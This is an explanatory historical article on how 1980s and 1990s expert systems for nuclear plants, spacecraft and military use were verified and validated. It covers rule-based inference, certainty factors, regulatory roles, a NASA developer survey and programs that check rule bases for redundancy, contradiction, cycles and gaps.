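# Verification and validation of expert systems in nuclear, aerospace and defense safety regulation, 1980s and 1990s

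## What were expert systems, and who had to judge them safe?

An expert system is a computer program that reaches conclusions by applying explicitly written knowledge, usually if-then rules, taken from human specialists. The first ones appeared in chemistry and medicine in the 1960s and 1970s. By the early 1980s engineers wanted them in reactor control rooms, spacecraft, cockpits and military headquarters, where a wrong answer could kill people. The organizations responsible for safety there then had to work out how to check such a program.

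Tye and Amrouni write in *EXPRIME*, a Canadian design paper of the mid-1980s, that early artificial intelligence aimed at general problem-solvers, but that these took too long to search their data, even on fast computers. Expert systems were a response to this problem, and relied instead on detailed knowledge of one narrow subject.

*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter by the builders of a Stanford program that advised physicians on treating infections, divides an expert system into two main parts. The knowledge base holds the rules and facts about the subject, and the inference engine is the general program that selects and applies the rules. Tye and Amrouni add a working memory, which stores the facts of the current case. Many sources instead use the broader name "knowledge-based system". Morell (1989), in *Use of Metaknowledge in the Verification of Knowledge-Based Systems*,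 defines such a system by the same separation between knowledge of a narrow field and a general method for solving problems.

### A worked run

Tye and Amrouni designed EXPRIME to help reactor operators through a loss-of-coolant accident, in which a break drains the water that cools the core. The four rules below are a shortened adaptation of their example. The advice in rule 4 appears in the paper as prose.

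1. IF coolant pressure or the coolant reserve is low, AND the containment building shows high pressure or radioactivity, THEN a loss-of-coolant accident is under way.
2. IF a loss-of-coolant accident is under way, AND coolant flow is low or neutron power is high, THEN the break is large.
3. IF a loss-of-coolant accident is under way, AND the cabinet around the east-side pipes is hotter than the west-side one, THEN the break is in the east header (a large pipe that joins many small ones).
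4. IF the break is large AND it is in the east header, THEN advise the operator to close the emergency-water valve to that header.

Suppose four facts arrive from the instruments: coolant pressure is low, containment pressure is high, coolant flow is low, and the east cabinet is hotter than the west.

| Cycle | Rules ready to fire | Rule that fires | What it adds to working memory |
|---|---|---|---|
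| 1 | 1 | 1 | A loss-of-coolant accident is under way |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 2 | The break is large |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | The break is in the east header |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | Advice: close the emergency-water valve to the east header |

The operator sees the diagnosis and the advice, and decides whether to close the valve. Most water pumped into a broken header runs out through the break, so closing the valve saves it for the intact pipes. The real design took more than forty such steps to locate the break with high confidence and produce the recommendation. When Tye and Amrouni wrote, they had not yet finished the engine or tested it against a simulated accident.

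In the second cycle, two rules were ready at once. The policy an engine uses to choose between them is called conflict resolution. In the run above, the engine fires rules in the order they are written. Other engines first fire the rule with the more specific conditions, the newest matching facts, or the highest priority number. Many also stop a rule from firing twice on the same facts; without this restriction, rule 1 would fire forever. The order doesn't affect the advice here, but it can when rules delete or change facts that other rules use.

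The run is an example of forward chaining, in which the engine starts from the data and works toward a conclusion. Backward chaining starts from a possible conclusion and looks for data to support it. To test whether the break is in the east header, a backward-chaining engine would find rule 3, see that it depends on a loss-of-coolant accident, go back to rule 1, and only then ask for the pressure readings. MYCIN mainly used backward chaining, which suited a consultation in which the program questioned a physician. Tye and Amrouni chose forward chaining because it responded faster to changes in the plant. They also had to allow for readings that changed while the engine was running. If coolant pressure went from low to high, EXPRIME recorded the change as a new fact, because the sequence could indicate a particular kind of accident.

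Specialists are seldom certain, so many systems attach a certainty factor to each rule. In EXPRIME this is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the specialist's confidence in the conclusion when all the conditions are certain. To combine factors, the engine converts each factor C into odds, R = C / (1 − C). If two independent rules support the same conclusion with factors of 0.8 and 0.75, the odds are 4 and 3. The engine multiplies them to get 12, which converts back to a factor of 12/13, or about 0.92.

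The paper's formula for a rule with uncertain conditions does not work so well. Take a rule with a factor of 0.8 and three conditions held at 0.75, 0.9 and 0.6. The procedure amounts to multiplying the odds of the conditions and dividing by the square of the rule's own odds:

R = (3 × 9 × 1.5) / 4² ≈ 2.53, which gives C ≈ 0.72.

If the rule's factor increases from 0.8 to 0.9, its odds become 9 and the result drops to 0.33. The figure for the rule's conclusion therefore falls as the specialist's confidence in the rule rises.

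### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification or has stated formal properties, such as consistency. The formula above would fail such a check, and one can show this by hand without knowing anything about reactors. By Tye and Amrouni's definition, a rule with a factor of 0.8 and fully certain conditions should yield 0.8, but the formula's answer approaches 1 as the conditions approach certainty.

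Validation means checking that a system does what its users need in its real setting. Another of EXPRIME's printed rules places the break in whichever of two coolant loops has the higher pressure. A break lets water out, so one would expect the broken loop to have the lower pressure. The rule may be a misprint, but it contradicts none of the other rules printed with it, so comparing the rules would not reveal the problem. Finding it would take a reactor engineer or a run on a good simulator.

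O'Keefe and O'Leary (*Expert system verification and validation*, 1993) repeat the slogan that verification is "building the system right" and validation is "building the right system". Usage at the time was much looser. Lydiard (*Overview of current practice and research initiatives for the verification and validation*, 1992) complained that authors kept redefining the terms and often used "verification", "validation" and "evaluation" interchangeably. Uhrig (*Use of Expert Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, 1989) took verification to mean that the developers had followed a specified engineering method. Preece (*Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*) used validation as the umbrella term for verification tests, which give a yes or a no, and evaluation tests, whose results need interpretation.

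Around 1990, a developer who told a safety reviewer that an expert system had passed validation might have meant very different things: that its rules were consistent, that it agreed with specialists on most test cases, or that operators found it useful.

### What the systems were meant to do

In nuclear plants, the case for expert systems rested largely on how people behave in emergencies. Tye and Amrouni cite a 1951 study of people in crises, in which about 15 percent acted in an organized and efficient way, about 70 percent were somewhat disoriented but still functioned, and the remaining 15 percent panicked or froze. A program could sort the alarms, suggest a diagnosis, or track the crew's place in the written emergency procedures. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) had a 601-rule system that tracked procedures using 380 plant readings refreshed every eight seconds. Uhrig reports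 a survey that counted 287 expert systems for the commercial power industry, 145 of them in the United States. Most of those already in operation were used outside the control room for more modest tasks, such as planning refueling or advising on welds.

Expert systems were proposed for space missions partly to reduce the cost of ground staff. Johnson, in *Validation of Highly Reliable, Real-Time Knowledge-Based Systems*, written at NASA's Langley Research Center, expected a space station to need large numbers of experts monitoring it around the clock unless software took over some of the work. Rushby and Crow (1990), in *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, studied a prototype that diagnosed faults in the Manned Maneuvering Unit, the jet-propelled backpack astronauts used to fly free of the shuttle. Designers also proposed an electronic "associate"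 to advise pilots in flight. Military staffs had a use for planning programs, which Tye and Amrouni describe as tools mostly for working out attacks.

An advisory system recommends actions to a person but does not carry them out. In Uhrig's example, a monitoring system compares readings with expected values and notifies the operator, while a control system goes on to open a valve. Nearly all the nuclear systems were advisory. At a meeting in Vienna in October 1988, specialists convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found only a small set of programs that controlled equipment directly, and they ruled out giving an expert system a role superior to a human's. The IAEA's *Use of Expert Systems in Nuclear Safety* (1990) records the meeting. The American systems that Uhrig described were all advisory, and only the one that presented emergency procedures dealt with safety-related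 equipment.

Johnson thought that having a pilot between an expert system and the aircraft's controls provided little protection. In an emergency, a pilot often has no time to consider how the program reached its conclusion and must follow its advice quickly, so a mistake in the advice leads to a mistake in flying the aircraft. She argued that a pilot who did have time would not have needed the program. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had an easier problem with an accident-assessment program meant for its own operations center. According to Uhrig, the safeguard against undue reliance was that the program's operator would be only one of several people discussing the accident. That works when there are several people and they have a few minutes to talk. *Expert systems and nuclear safety*, an account of joint work by the commission and EPRI, sensibly treated human control as something to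 establish through validation tests with real people using the system.

### Regulators and owners

Who judged a system safe depended on who owned the machine it went into. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed power plants that utilities owned and ran, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified civil aircraft that manufacturers built and airlines flew. Both agencies were regulators in the strict sense because they could refuse permission to an outside company.

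NASA and the armed services, by contrast, qualified systems that they owned or were buying. They set the conditions and decided when a system had met them. Johnson describes NASA's arrangement for software in general. A safety assessment team reviewed a space system periodically during its development, and the developers of a system for an experimental aircraft had to convince a NASA safety team that it was reliable before flight tests could begin. Such a team could hold up a project, but the agency that employed the team also wanted the project to fly and bore the loss if the project failed.

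The two kinds of scrutiny may have looked much alike to a developer. Johnson says that the Air Force followed procedures similar to NASA's in enforcing its software standard, as did the FAA for civil aircraft. Assessment teams, she says, typically relied on evidence that the developers had kept strictly to good engineering practice, documents that traced the program back to its specification, and an absence of serious errors in testing. Developers who built an expert system by trial and error, without much of a specification, would have had trouble supplying the first two. In her view, the largest obstacle to using an expert system in a critical role was decision-makers' blanket lack of confidence in such systems.

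Research institutes, contractors and international bodies wrote most of the literature on the subject, and they had no power to approve or forbid anything. EPRI did research for the electricity industry. The IAEA report carries a notice that the views in it are not necessarily those of member governments. The fullest set of nuclear guidelines is *Guidelines for the Verification and Validation of Expert System Software and Conventional Software* (1995). It has an NRC report number on its cover, but Miller, Hayes and Mirsky wrote it as employees of a contractor, Science Applications International Corporation. Its methods were recommendations to the NRC and the industry, and would have become requirements only if the NRC had adopted them.

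### Outline, 1982 to 1998

- **1982.** Nelson (1982), in *REACTOR*, describes an accident adviser for reactor operators, then under development at the contractor EG&G Idaho. At Stanford, researchers write what Preece calls the first program for checking a rule base.
- **1985.** The aerospace company Lockheed begins work on a series of rule-checking tools.
- **1986.** NASA Langley starts its research on validating knowledge-based systems.
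- **1987–1988.** Two final reports appear on verification and validation of expert systems for nuclear plants.
- **September 1988.** Lockheed begins a contract for the US Air Force that leads to Rome Laboratory's *Validation of Knowledge Based Systems*; it runs until December 1990.
- **October 1988.** The IAEA holds its Vienna meeting, and publishes the report in February 1990.
- **1990.** EPRI and the NRC set up a joint project, which *Expert system verification and validation for nuclear power industry applications* announces with the warning that certifying the knowledge base will be the main difficulty. In December, Rushby and Crow publish their study of the maneuvering-unit prototype.
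- **1992–1993.** Several groups, among them the contractor on the NRC and EPRI project, report experiments on how well the checking methods themselves perform.
- **March 1995.** The NRC publishes the contractor's guidelines in eight volumes.
- **1998.** The International Electrotechnical Commission issues the first parts of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems that sets the strictness of checking by integrity level, a grade of how dependable a system must be.

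## Why was a rule base thought harder to verify than ordinary software?

To verify an ordinary program, a reviewer traces each written requirement through the design into the code and tests whether the finished program meets it. By the late 1980s many engineers thought this procedure would not work for a rule base. Others, including a group at NASA's Johnson Space Center, thought the procedure was sound but expert system developers weren't following it.

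### Nothing to check against

Green and Keyes complained in a 1987 conference paper that the requirements for an expert system were often missing, vague or changing rapidly. Some customers did not understand their own needs. Others left requirements out of the contract because they found them too constraining or not worth the money. Rushby quotes the paper at length in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (1988) and adds that a system already in use can fail without anyone noticing if nobody has specified the correct behavior, because almost any output looks reasonable at the time. A mistake about an engine, for example, may be discovered only when a mechanic takes the engine apart.

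Some of this was neglect, but Lydiard argued that even a conscientious developer would struggle, because much of the know-how for the task exists only in the skills of the people who do it. They make judgments without noticing, and often nobody can say reliably which information they rely on, let alone how they combine it.

Rushby proposed a partial way around this. He separated service requirements, such as input formats and processing speed, from competency requirements, which concern the knowledge. Service requirements can be as strict for an expert system as for any other program. For competency, he wanted one statement of how well the system should perform and another of how badly it may perform. His example was a program from his institute, SRI International, that planned how to load army vehicles onto transport aircraft. The best loading plan is hard to define and even harder to recognize.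 But if the crew drop the vehicles by parachute, the aircraft must stay in balance at every stage of the unloading, and a second program can check that by calculating the center of gravity. This approach works well for planning but helps less with diagnosis, where a wrong answer may look as plausible as the right one.

Developers also started building before they wrote requirements, which left a reviewer little to trace. They built a small prototype, showed it to the specialist, corrected it and kept adding rules. Gilstrap, in *Validation and Verification of Expert Systems*, written for NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, explained that nobody knows at the outset whether a program can reproduce the specialist's reasoning. Goddard therefore advised developers to put off writing requirements until they had resolved the major uncertainties, which usually meant after the prototype's field stage.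 Rushby called the general practice tinkering and noted that it often had no clear objective for judging when the system was finished. Lydiard added that developers who add a function to the existing system, instead of building it separately, have to verify the whole system again.

### Rules that affect one another

Advocates of expert systems liked to say that one could add a rule without touching the others. In a conventional program, someone who adds a procedure must also edit the code that calls it. A rule needs no caller, because it becomes ready to fire whenever its conditions match the facts. But the person who adds it then has no particular reason to look at the rest of the program. Here is an invented example with two rules:

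1. IF a coolant pump has stopped, THEN record a fault.
2. IF there is no fault on record, THEN advise the operator that the plant is ready to start.

An electrician now adds a third:

3. IF a corridor lamp has failed, THEN record a fault.

Rule 3 is correct, since a dead lamp is a fault. But the next time a lamp fails, the operator no longer gets the message that the plant is ready, even though every pump is running and nobody has edited rule 2. Whoever wrote rule 2 took "fault" to mean one that matters for starting the plant.

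Interactions between rules are easy to spot in a set of three, but EPRI's 601-rule procedure tracker contained 180,300 pairs of rules, and longer chains add far more combinations. In *Rule Groupings*, written at NASA Langley, Mehrotra argues that conventional code is easier to verify because programmers divide it into procedures with defined inputs and outputs, which a tester can take one at a time. Rules have no such boundaries. *Designing a Testing Strategy for Expert Systems* (1988), from Virginia Tech, calls the knowledge base "a huge non-modular program" and judges it impractical to test a finished one by tracing its paths. *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method* reports that new rules were very easy to add but invariably affected the system's existing performance. In *A software engineering methodology for rule-based systems* (1990), Jacob and Froscher of the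 US Naval Research Laboratory proposed sorting the rules into groups and concentrating on the facts that pass between groups, and Mehrotra was working on a similar idea.

The lamp example also shows that a reviewer cannot always predict the system's output from the rules alone, because the output can depend on which rule the engine fires first. Suppose a coolant pump has stopped and no fault is on record yet, so rules 1 and 2 can both fire. If the engine fires rule 1 first, it records the fault and rule 2 no longer applies. If it fires rule 2 first, it reports to the operator that the plant is ready to start, even though the pump has stopped.

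Rushby warned that conflict resolution could be sensitive to small variations in the input, or even to irrelevant material in the knowledge base, so that similar inputs produce very different outputs. That makes it risky to infer from one successful test that a similar case will also work. Becker, Green and Bhatnagar, in *Evidence flow graph methods for validation and verification of expert systems*, analyzed a simple rule base that contained errors and found that its output could depend on the order in which the data arrived. Reading the engine's specification would help, but O'Keefe and O'Leary say that such specifications were rare. Some engines also skipped logical checks to run faster. Interpreters for the logic language Prolog, for example, omit a check that stops a variable from matching an expression containing itself, so they can draw conclusions that do not follow.

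Certainty factors also make rules interact in a subtler way. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, a 1980s Stanford paper by Heckerman and Horvitz, separates two claims that people had treated as one. The first, that a developer can add a rule without rewriting the others, is true by design. The second, that the old rules remain valid after the addition, rarely holds for uncertain rules. It does hold in strict logic, where a fact once proved stays proved. (Rule 2 above falls outside strict logic because it draws a conclusion from the absence of a fact.)

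In one example, a man hears that his burglar alarm is ringing, then learns from the radio of an earthquake that could also have set it off. Suppose that burglaries and earthquakes each happen on one day in a thousand, independently, and that either one always triggers the alarm and nothing else does. Given only the alarm, the chance of a burglary is about one half. Given the earthquake as well, it falls back to one in a thousand. The rule "IF alarm THEN burglary" has a single fixed certainty factor, which cannot be right in both cases. A developer who adds correct rules about earthquakes therefore makes the burglary rule wrong without changing it.

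Heckerman and Horvitz show that a fixed factor is right only if the pieces of evidence are independent, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. This condition generally fails with three or more rival hypotheses, and a diagnostic program nearly always has more than two possible diagnoses. Suppose there are three urns, one with only white balls, one with only black and one with equal numbers of each. You draw from one of them, putting the ball back each time. If the first ball is black, you have learned nothing about whether the urn is the mixed one, but if a black ball follows a white one, it must be. The rule "IF black THEN mixed urn" therefore needs a factor of 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

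### What specialists could not supply

Even without such interactions, a rule base can be wrong because its individual rules are wrong. Rushby quotes the software engineer David Parnas, who thought that rules obtained by studying people turned out to be inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate. Rushby also cites psychological evidence that people often misreport how they think, which makes introspection a poor way to collect rules. The format adds to the problem, because specialists asked for if-then rules will supply them whether or not they think that way.

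Specialists may also contradict each other. Gilstrap suggests settling such disputes with the analytic hierarchy process, which ranks options by comparing them two at a time. It works even when preferences are circular, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The method produces a decision but does not show which specialist is right about the machine.

O'Keefe and O'Leary argue that an expert system is harder to verify because it is both software and a model of human knowledge, and no model is perfect. A developer can remove every programming error and still have a wrong model. Testing may not reveal that the model is wrong, since the specialist is often the only source of correct answers.

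### The case that developers were to blame

Culbert, Riley and Savely (1987), of the Johnson Space Center, were much more optimistic in *Approaches to the verification of rule-based expert systems*. They argued that expert systems are computer programs, so the ordinary definitions of verification and validation apply. They attributed the main difficulty to development methods that did not support checking. In their view, if developers documented their requirements properly, verification was possible and "may be easier than with conventional code", though some inherent differences would remain. A companion paper, *An expert system development methodology which supports verification and validation*, gives the same explanation and proposes review by panels, which NASA already used for flight techniques.

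O'Keefe and O'Leary thought the claim that rule bases are easier to verify than conventional software was "only marginally true". They wrote that a small rule base may be easier to verify than a large Fortran program, but a large one has the same problems as any large software project. There are some grounds for the claim. Rushby gives the example of temperature conversion, where a knowledge-based system can hold the single statement C = (F − 32) × 5/9 and use it in both directions, while a conventional program needs a separate instruction for each. A reactor engineer who cannot program can also read a rule about a broken pipe and say whether it is right.

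Lydiard blamed the technology less than the complexity of the systems and the way people built them. Conventional projects also had poor specifications, though less often, and some were becoming just as complex. The argument made at NASA was different. If the trouble is that nobody can say how a good diagnostician works, neither rewriting the program in Fortran nor using a better development method would remove it. Mehrotra compared rule bases to conventional software before programmers learned to divide it into well-structured units, so the lack of boundaries need not be permanent.

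Green and Keyes described a vicious circle that could have kept expert systems from being verified, whatever the original cause. Customers did not demand verification because no one knew how to do it, no one knew how because no one had tried, and no one tried because customers did not demand it. If they were right, the shortage of working methods around 1987 was only weak evidence that such methods were impossible.

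### What sixty projects reported

French, Culbert and Hamilton later wrote in *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation* that the supposed differences between expert systems and ordinary software had rested on theoretical arguments and limited personal experience. To get better evidence, Kelley, Hamilton and Culbert surveyed or interviewed developers from sixty expert system projects and reported the results in *Knowledge-Based System V&V in the Space Station Freedom Program*. Seventy people answered the questionnaire, 93 percent of them developers. About 73 percent of the systems were in aerospace, and 70 percent were operational. The average system had taken 23 person-months to build. The answers are mostly the developers' own estimates, and Culbert had co-written the 1987 paper that blamed development methods.

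Fifty-two percent of the systems had no documented requirements. Developers relied instead on prototypes or on consulting the specialist. Yet only 35 percent of respondents said that requirements were hard to develop, and 25 percent said that they were easy. Several interviewees associated requirements with a rigid, formal style of development that they thought unsuitable, or even disastrous, for expert systems. French and colleagues found the same attitude among space shuttle flight controllers, who regarded requirements as "more of an enemy than a friend". When the team helped one group of controllers write a requirements document, most of the information already existed, but nobody had collected it.

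Checking took 24 percent of development effort on average. Two-thirds of respondents used functional testing, which compares outputs with expected results, and 59 percent had the specialist check the knowledge base. Structural testing, which is meant to exercise every part of the program, was reported by 44 percent, but the interviews showed that it was often weak. Many developers never measured how many of their rules the tests had fired. They generally tested each rule as if it stood alone, and apparently none tried to cover interactions between rules.

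Developers were divided on how hard all this was. A third called it easy and another third of medium difficulty, while 27 percent called it hard and 5 percent impossible. Every user called it hard, but there were only about five users in the sample. The most frequently cited problems were:

| Problem | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Determining how much the tests cover | 63% |
| Validating the knowledge | 60% |
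| Complexity of the problem | 40% |
| Analyzing real-time performance | 33% |
| Modularity | 27% |
| Configuration management (keeping track of versions and changes) | 20% |
| Certification | 11% |

The figure for test coverage partly reflects a lack of training. According to French and colleagues, many of the developers were specialists in the subject who had little programming experience and had not heard of existing coverage techniques. French and Hamilton (1992) wrote NASA's later training material for readers with little or no background in verification. A lack of training explains less of the difficulty in validating knowledge. Kelley and colleagues repeat a textbook's paradox that the more competent specialists become, the less able they are to describe how they solve problems. The low figure for certification fits the circle that Green and Keyes described, since developers will not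 find certification a problem if nobody asks them to certify a system. One respondent said that a system was "just a prototype" but had many users.

The survey gives less support to the fear of interacting rules. About 77 percent of respondents said that changes only occasionally caused unexpected behavior. Only seven used certainty factors, so Heckerman and Horvitz's argument applied to few of these systems. But developers who don't test interactions, and often have no written requirements, will miss some of the unexpected behavior. The respondents' systems were also fairly small. By contrast, XCON, which configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation, grew to 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. Its maintenance problems led the company to develop a new rule language, as Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991) note in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*.

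Respondents also reported that three-quarters of the systems were less accurate than expected, but 96 percent of those with an opinion thought their system was at least as reliable as typical conventional software. French and colleagues could not tell whether the systems were poor or the expectations were too high.

Kelley and colleagues then reviewed the space station program's software rules, which were written without expert systems in mind. They reduced the rules to 50 distinct requirements for verification and validation and asked which ones an expert system could meet.

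| Finding | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Applies equally to any software | 27 |
| Developers can meet it with existing processes | 7 |
| Hard to meet because it assumes detailed written requirements | 5 |
| Hard to meet because it assumes a fixed sequence of development phases | 4 |
| Hard or impossible to meet for other reasons | 7 |

Of the 50 requirements, 34 posed no special problem, and nine more were hard to meet because of how people developed expert systems. This favors Culbert's side of the argument. Four of the remaining seven concerned the rules themselves. It was difficult to say which rules formed a module, trace a requirement to particular rules, list the paths through the program, or predict its response time. A fifth was independent verification, which might not be feasible when a project depended so heavily on its own specialist. For a safety reviewer, losing path coverage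 and an independent check could matter more than meeting most of the 34.

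## How can a program find faults in a set of rules?

Checking 200 rules against one another means comparing 19,900 pairs, which is too many for a person to do reliably, so from 1982 several groups wrote programs to do it. These programs use static checks, which examine the rules without running the system. They look for anomalies, which are patterns, such as a contradiction or an unreachable rule, that suggest an error without proving one. Most of these checks need no written requirements, because a contradiction is suspicious whatever the subject.

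### Four anomalies

Early papers mostly defined anomalies by example, and different programs used the same word for different things. *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) used logic to define four types of anomaly. In the table below, K is the rule base and E is a set of inputs that could occur in practice. A final conclusion is one that the system reports to its user. An impermissible set is a group of statements that the specialists say cannot all be true, such as "the patient is male" and "the patient is pregnant".

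| Anomaly | In logic | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | For every E, K and K without rule r give the same final conclusions | Deleting the rule never changes the output |
| Ambivalence | For some E, every member of an impermissible set follows from K and E | The rules contradict each other on a possible input |
| Circularity | The conclusion of each rule in a chain is a condition of the next, and the last rule's conclusion is a condition of the first | The reasoning can go around in a loop |
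| Deficiency | For some E, no final conclusion follows from K and E | The system has nothing to report for a possible input |

The simplest kind of redundancy is subsumption. If two rules have the same conclusion, and the second has all the conditions of the first plus some more, the first rule subsumes the second, and the second adds nothing.

The following invented rule base advises the operator of a cooling circuit. Its four yes-or-no inputs are whether the pressure is low, whether the floor under the pipes is wet, and whether each of two pumps is running. Its developers have declared "shut down" and "carry on" an impermissible set.

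1. IF the pressure is low OR the floor is wet, THEN there is a leak.
2. IF the pressure is low AND the floor is wet, THEN there is a leak.
3. IF there is a leak, THEN the coolant level is falling.
4. IF the coolant level is falling, THEN there is a leak.
5. IF the coolant level is falling, THEN advise the operator to shut down.
6. IF the floor is dry AND at least one pump is running, THEN advise the operator to carry on.

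With four inputs there are sixteen possible cases:

| Case | Pressure low | Floor wet | Main pump running | Backup pump running | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Shut down |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Shut down |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Shut down |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Shut down |
| 5 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | **Both** |
| 6 | Yes | No | Yes | No | **Both** |
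| 7 | Yes | No | No | Yes | **Both** |
| 8 | Yes | No | No | No | Shut down |
| 9 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Shut down |
| 10 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Shut down |
| 11 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Shut down |
| 12 | No | Yes | No | No | Shut down |
| 13 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Carry on |
| 14 | No | No | Yes | No | Carry on |
| 15 | No | No | No | Yes | Carry on |
| 16 | No | No | No | No | **None** |

The rules contain all four anomalies. Rule 1 subsumes rule 2, and rules 3 and 4 form a cycle. In cases 5 to 7 the operator receives both pieces of advice. No two rules contradict each other directly, because rule 5 mentions only the coolant level and rule 6 only the floor and the pumps. The contradiction appears only when one follows the chain from low pressure through rules 1, 3 and 5. In case 16 both pumps have stopped and the operator gets no advice.

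Rule 4 is also redundant by the definition above, because only rule 3 can conclude that the level is falling, and by then the leak is already recorded.

A person still has to decide which anomalies are errors. *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification* gives examples from working systems, which Preece and Shinghal checked with their own program, COVER. In NASA's fault-diagnosis prototype for the Manned Maneuvering Unit, one rule required the automatic attitude hold to be off while the gyro was on. That combination is impossible, so the rule could never fire. This was a plain mistake, as the condition should have been "on".

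Some of the anomalies that a checking program reports are harmless. A telephone fault-diagnosis system at Bell Canada contained a subsumed rule that its designer had put there on purpose. The inference engine tried rules in the order they appeared, so the more specific rule went first and the general one served as a default. COVER also reported a missing rule for a case that didn't need one, in which the repairer had replaced a fuse although none had blown. Cycles are often harmless too, because many engines stop a rule from firing twice on the same facts.

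### Comparing rules in pairs

TEIRESIAS, an earlier tool for MYCIN, helped a specialist trace the rules behind a wrong diagnosis. The Stanford checker of 1982 instead examined rules as developers entered them (Tsai, Vishnuvajjala and Zhang, 1997, *Verification and Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*). It was built for ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised on cancer treatment.

Preece and colleagues describe how the ONCOCIN checker works. It first collects the rules that set the same item in the same context, and arranges them in a table with one column for each condition. A dash means that the rule ignores that condition. For the advice in the example, the table looks like this, with rule 6 split in two because each row can hold only conditions joined by "and":

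| Rule | Level falling | Floor wet | Main pump running | Backup pump running | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes | – | – | – | Shut down |
| 6a | – | No | Yes | – | Carry on |
| 6b | – | No | – | Yes | Carry on |

The checker then compares every pair of rows. If one row has all the other's conditions, the checker reports subsumption when their conclusions are the same and a conflict when they differ. This comparison finds rule 2 in the table for leaks. It finds nothing in the table for advice, and so misses the contradiction, because neither rule 5 nor rule 6 includes all the other's conditions.

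Finally, the checker generates every combination of values in the table and looks for any that no row covers. Five of the sixteen combinations here have no matching row. One is the real gap, with a dry floor, a steady level and both pumps stopped. The other four have a wet floor and a steady level, which rules 1 and 3 make impossible, but the checker can't exclude them because it doesn't follow chains of rules.

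Lockheed's CHECK program (1985) compared every pair of rules in the whole rule base. It recorded the results in three tables, which compared conditions with conditions, conclusions with conclusions, and conclusions with conditions. The third table showed which rules could feed which others, so CHECK could search it for loops and would find the one between rules 3 and 4. It would also find rule 2. But it reported a conflict only if two rules had identical conditions, so it too would miss the contradiction.

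### Working out what supports each conclusion

To find the contradiction, a checker has to trace each conclusion back to the inputs. Allen Ginsberg's KB-Reducer, written at AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1987, did this for a whole rule base. Preece and colleagues set out the procedure:

1. Sort the rules into levels. A rule that uses only inputs is at level 0, and any other rule is one level above the highest rule it depends on.
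2. Starting at level 0, work out the smallest sets of inputs that make each rule fire.
3. Add these sets to the list for the rule's conclusion, and drop any set that contains a smaller one already on the list.
4. Compare the lists of conclusions that must not occur together.

The cycle blocks the first step, since rules 3 and 4 would each have to be one level above the other. KB-Reducer therefore detects every cycle but cannot go on until someone breaks it. With rule 4 deleted, the lists are:

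| Conclusion | Smallest sets of inputs that support it |
|---|---|
| Leak | {pressure low}, {floor wet} |
| Level falling | {pressure low}, {floor wet} |
| Shut down | {pressure low}, {floor wet} |
| Carry on | {floor dry, main pump running}, {floor dry, backup pump running} |

Rule 2 would add the set {pressure low, floor wet}, but this contains {pressure low}, so the program drops it and reports the rule as redundant. To look for contradictions, the program joins each set for "shut down" to each set for "carry on". The floor cannot be both wet and dry, so only two combinations are possible. Both have low pressure and a dry floor, one with the main pump running and the other with the backup pump running. Together they describe exactly cases 5, 6 and 7.

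COVER, developed at Concordia University in Montreal, looks for missing rules, which KB-Reducer did not do. It works backward from the final conclusions that the user selects, builds lists like KB-Reducer's, and then searches for combinations of inputs that support none of those conclusions. To keep the search manageable, COVER combines only inputs that the existing rules connect, and it tries small combinations first. Once it finds a gap, it skips every larger combination that contains the same inputs.

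One rule base had 162 rules and 16 items with six possible values each. A full table would need 6<sup>16</sup> combinations, about 2.8 trillion, but COVER generated only 168,000. For another rule base, with 49 items of three possible values each, it generated 11,000 combinations instead of about 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup>.

The shortcuts also make the results less exact. In the cooling example, COVER's procedure would flag normal pressure, a stopped main pump and a stopped backup pump as three separate values that support no advice. Someone would still have to combine these with a dry floor to find case 16. Preece and colleagues acknowledge that COVER may miss a gap if no rule connects the inputs involved. They argue that the alternative is a large number of meaningless combinations, most of which the developer would have to throw away.

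### Finding the gap with algebra

The Federal Highway Administration's *Verification, Validation and Evaluation of Expert Systems, Volume I, A FHWA Handbook* (1995), a draft for developers of transportation software, uses Boolean algebra. To test for completeness, a developer joins all the possible final conclusions with "or", then replaces each conclusion with the conditions of the rules that produce it, repeating until only inputs remain. The rule base is complete if the resulting expression is always true.

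Let P stand for low pressure, W for a wet floor, and M and B for a running main and backup pump. With rule 4 deleted, "shut down" becomes (P or W), and "carry on" becomes (not W and (M or B)). Joining them gives:

(P or W) or (not W and (M or B)) = P or W or M or B

This is false only if all four inputs are "no", which is case 16.

To test for consistency, join the conclusions that must not occur together with "and". The result should always be false:

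(P or W) and (not W and (M or B)) = P and not W and (M or B)

This expression is true in cases 5, 6 and 7. The algebra finds both faults exactly and can be quicker than listing every case, but it is easy to make mistakes when working by hand. The handbook makes one when it describes a pair of rules as incomplete, then simplifies "(A and B) or (not A and not B)" to "true" and describes the same pair as complete. The expression is false whenever only one of A and B is true.

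### What EVA added

After CHECK, Lockheed started a much larger project, the Expert Systems Validation Associate (EVA). It was meant to work with many rule languages by translating them into a common logical form. Stachowitz, Chang and colleagues describe the plan in *Building Validation Tools For Knowledge-Based Systems*.

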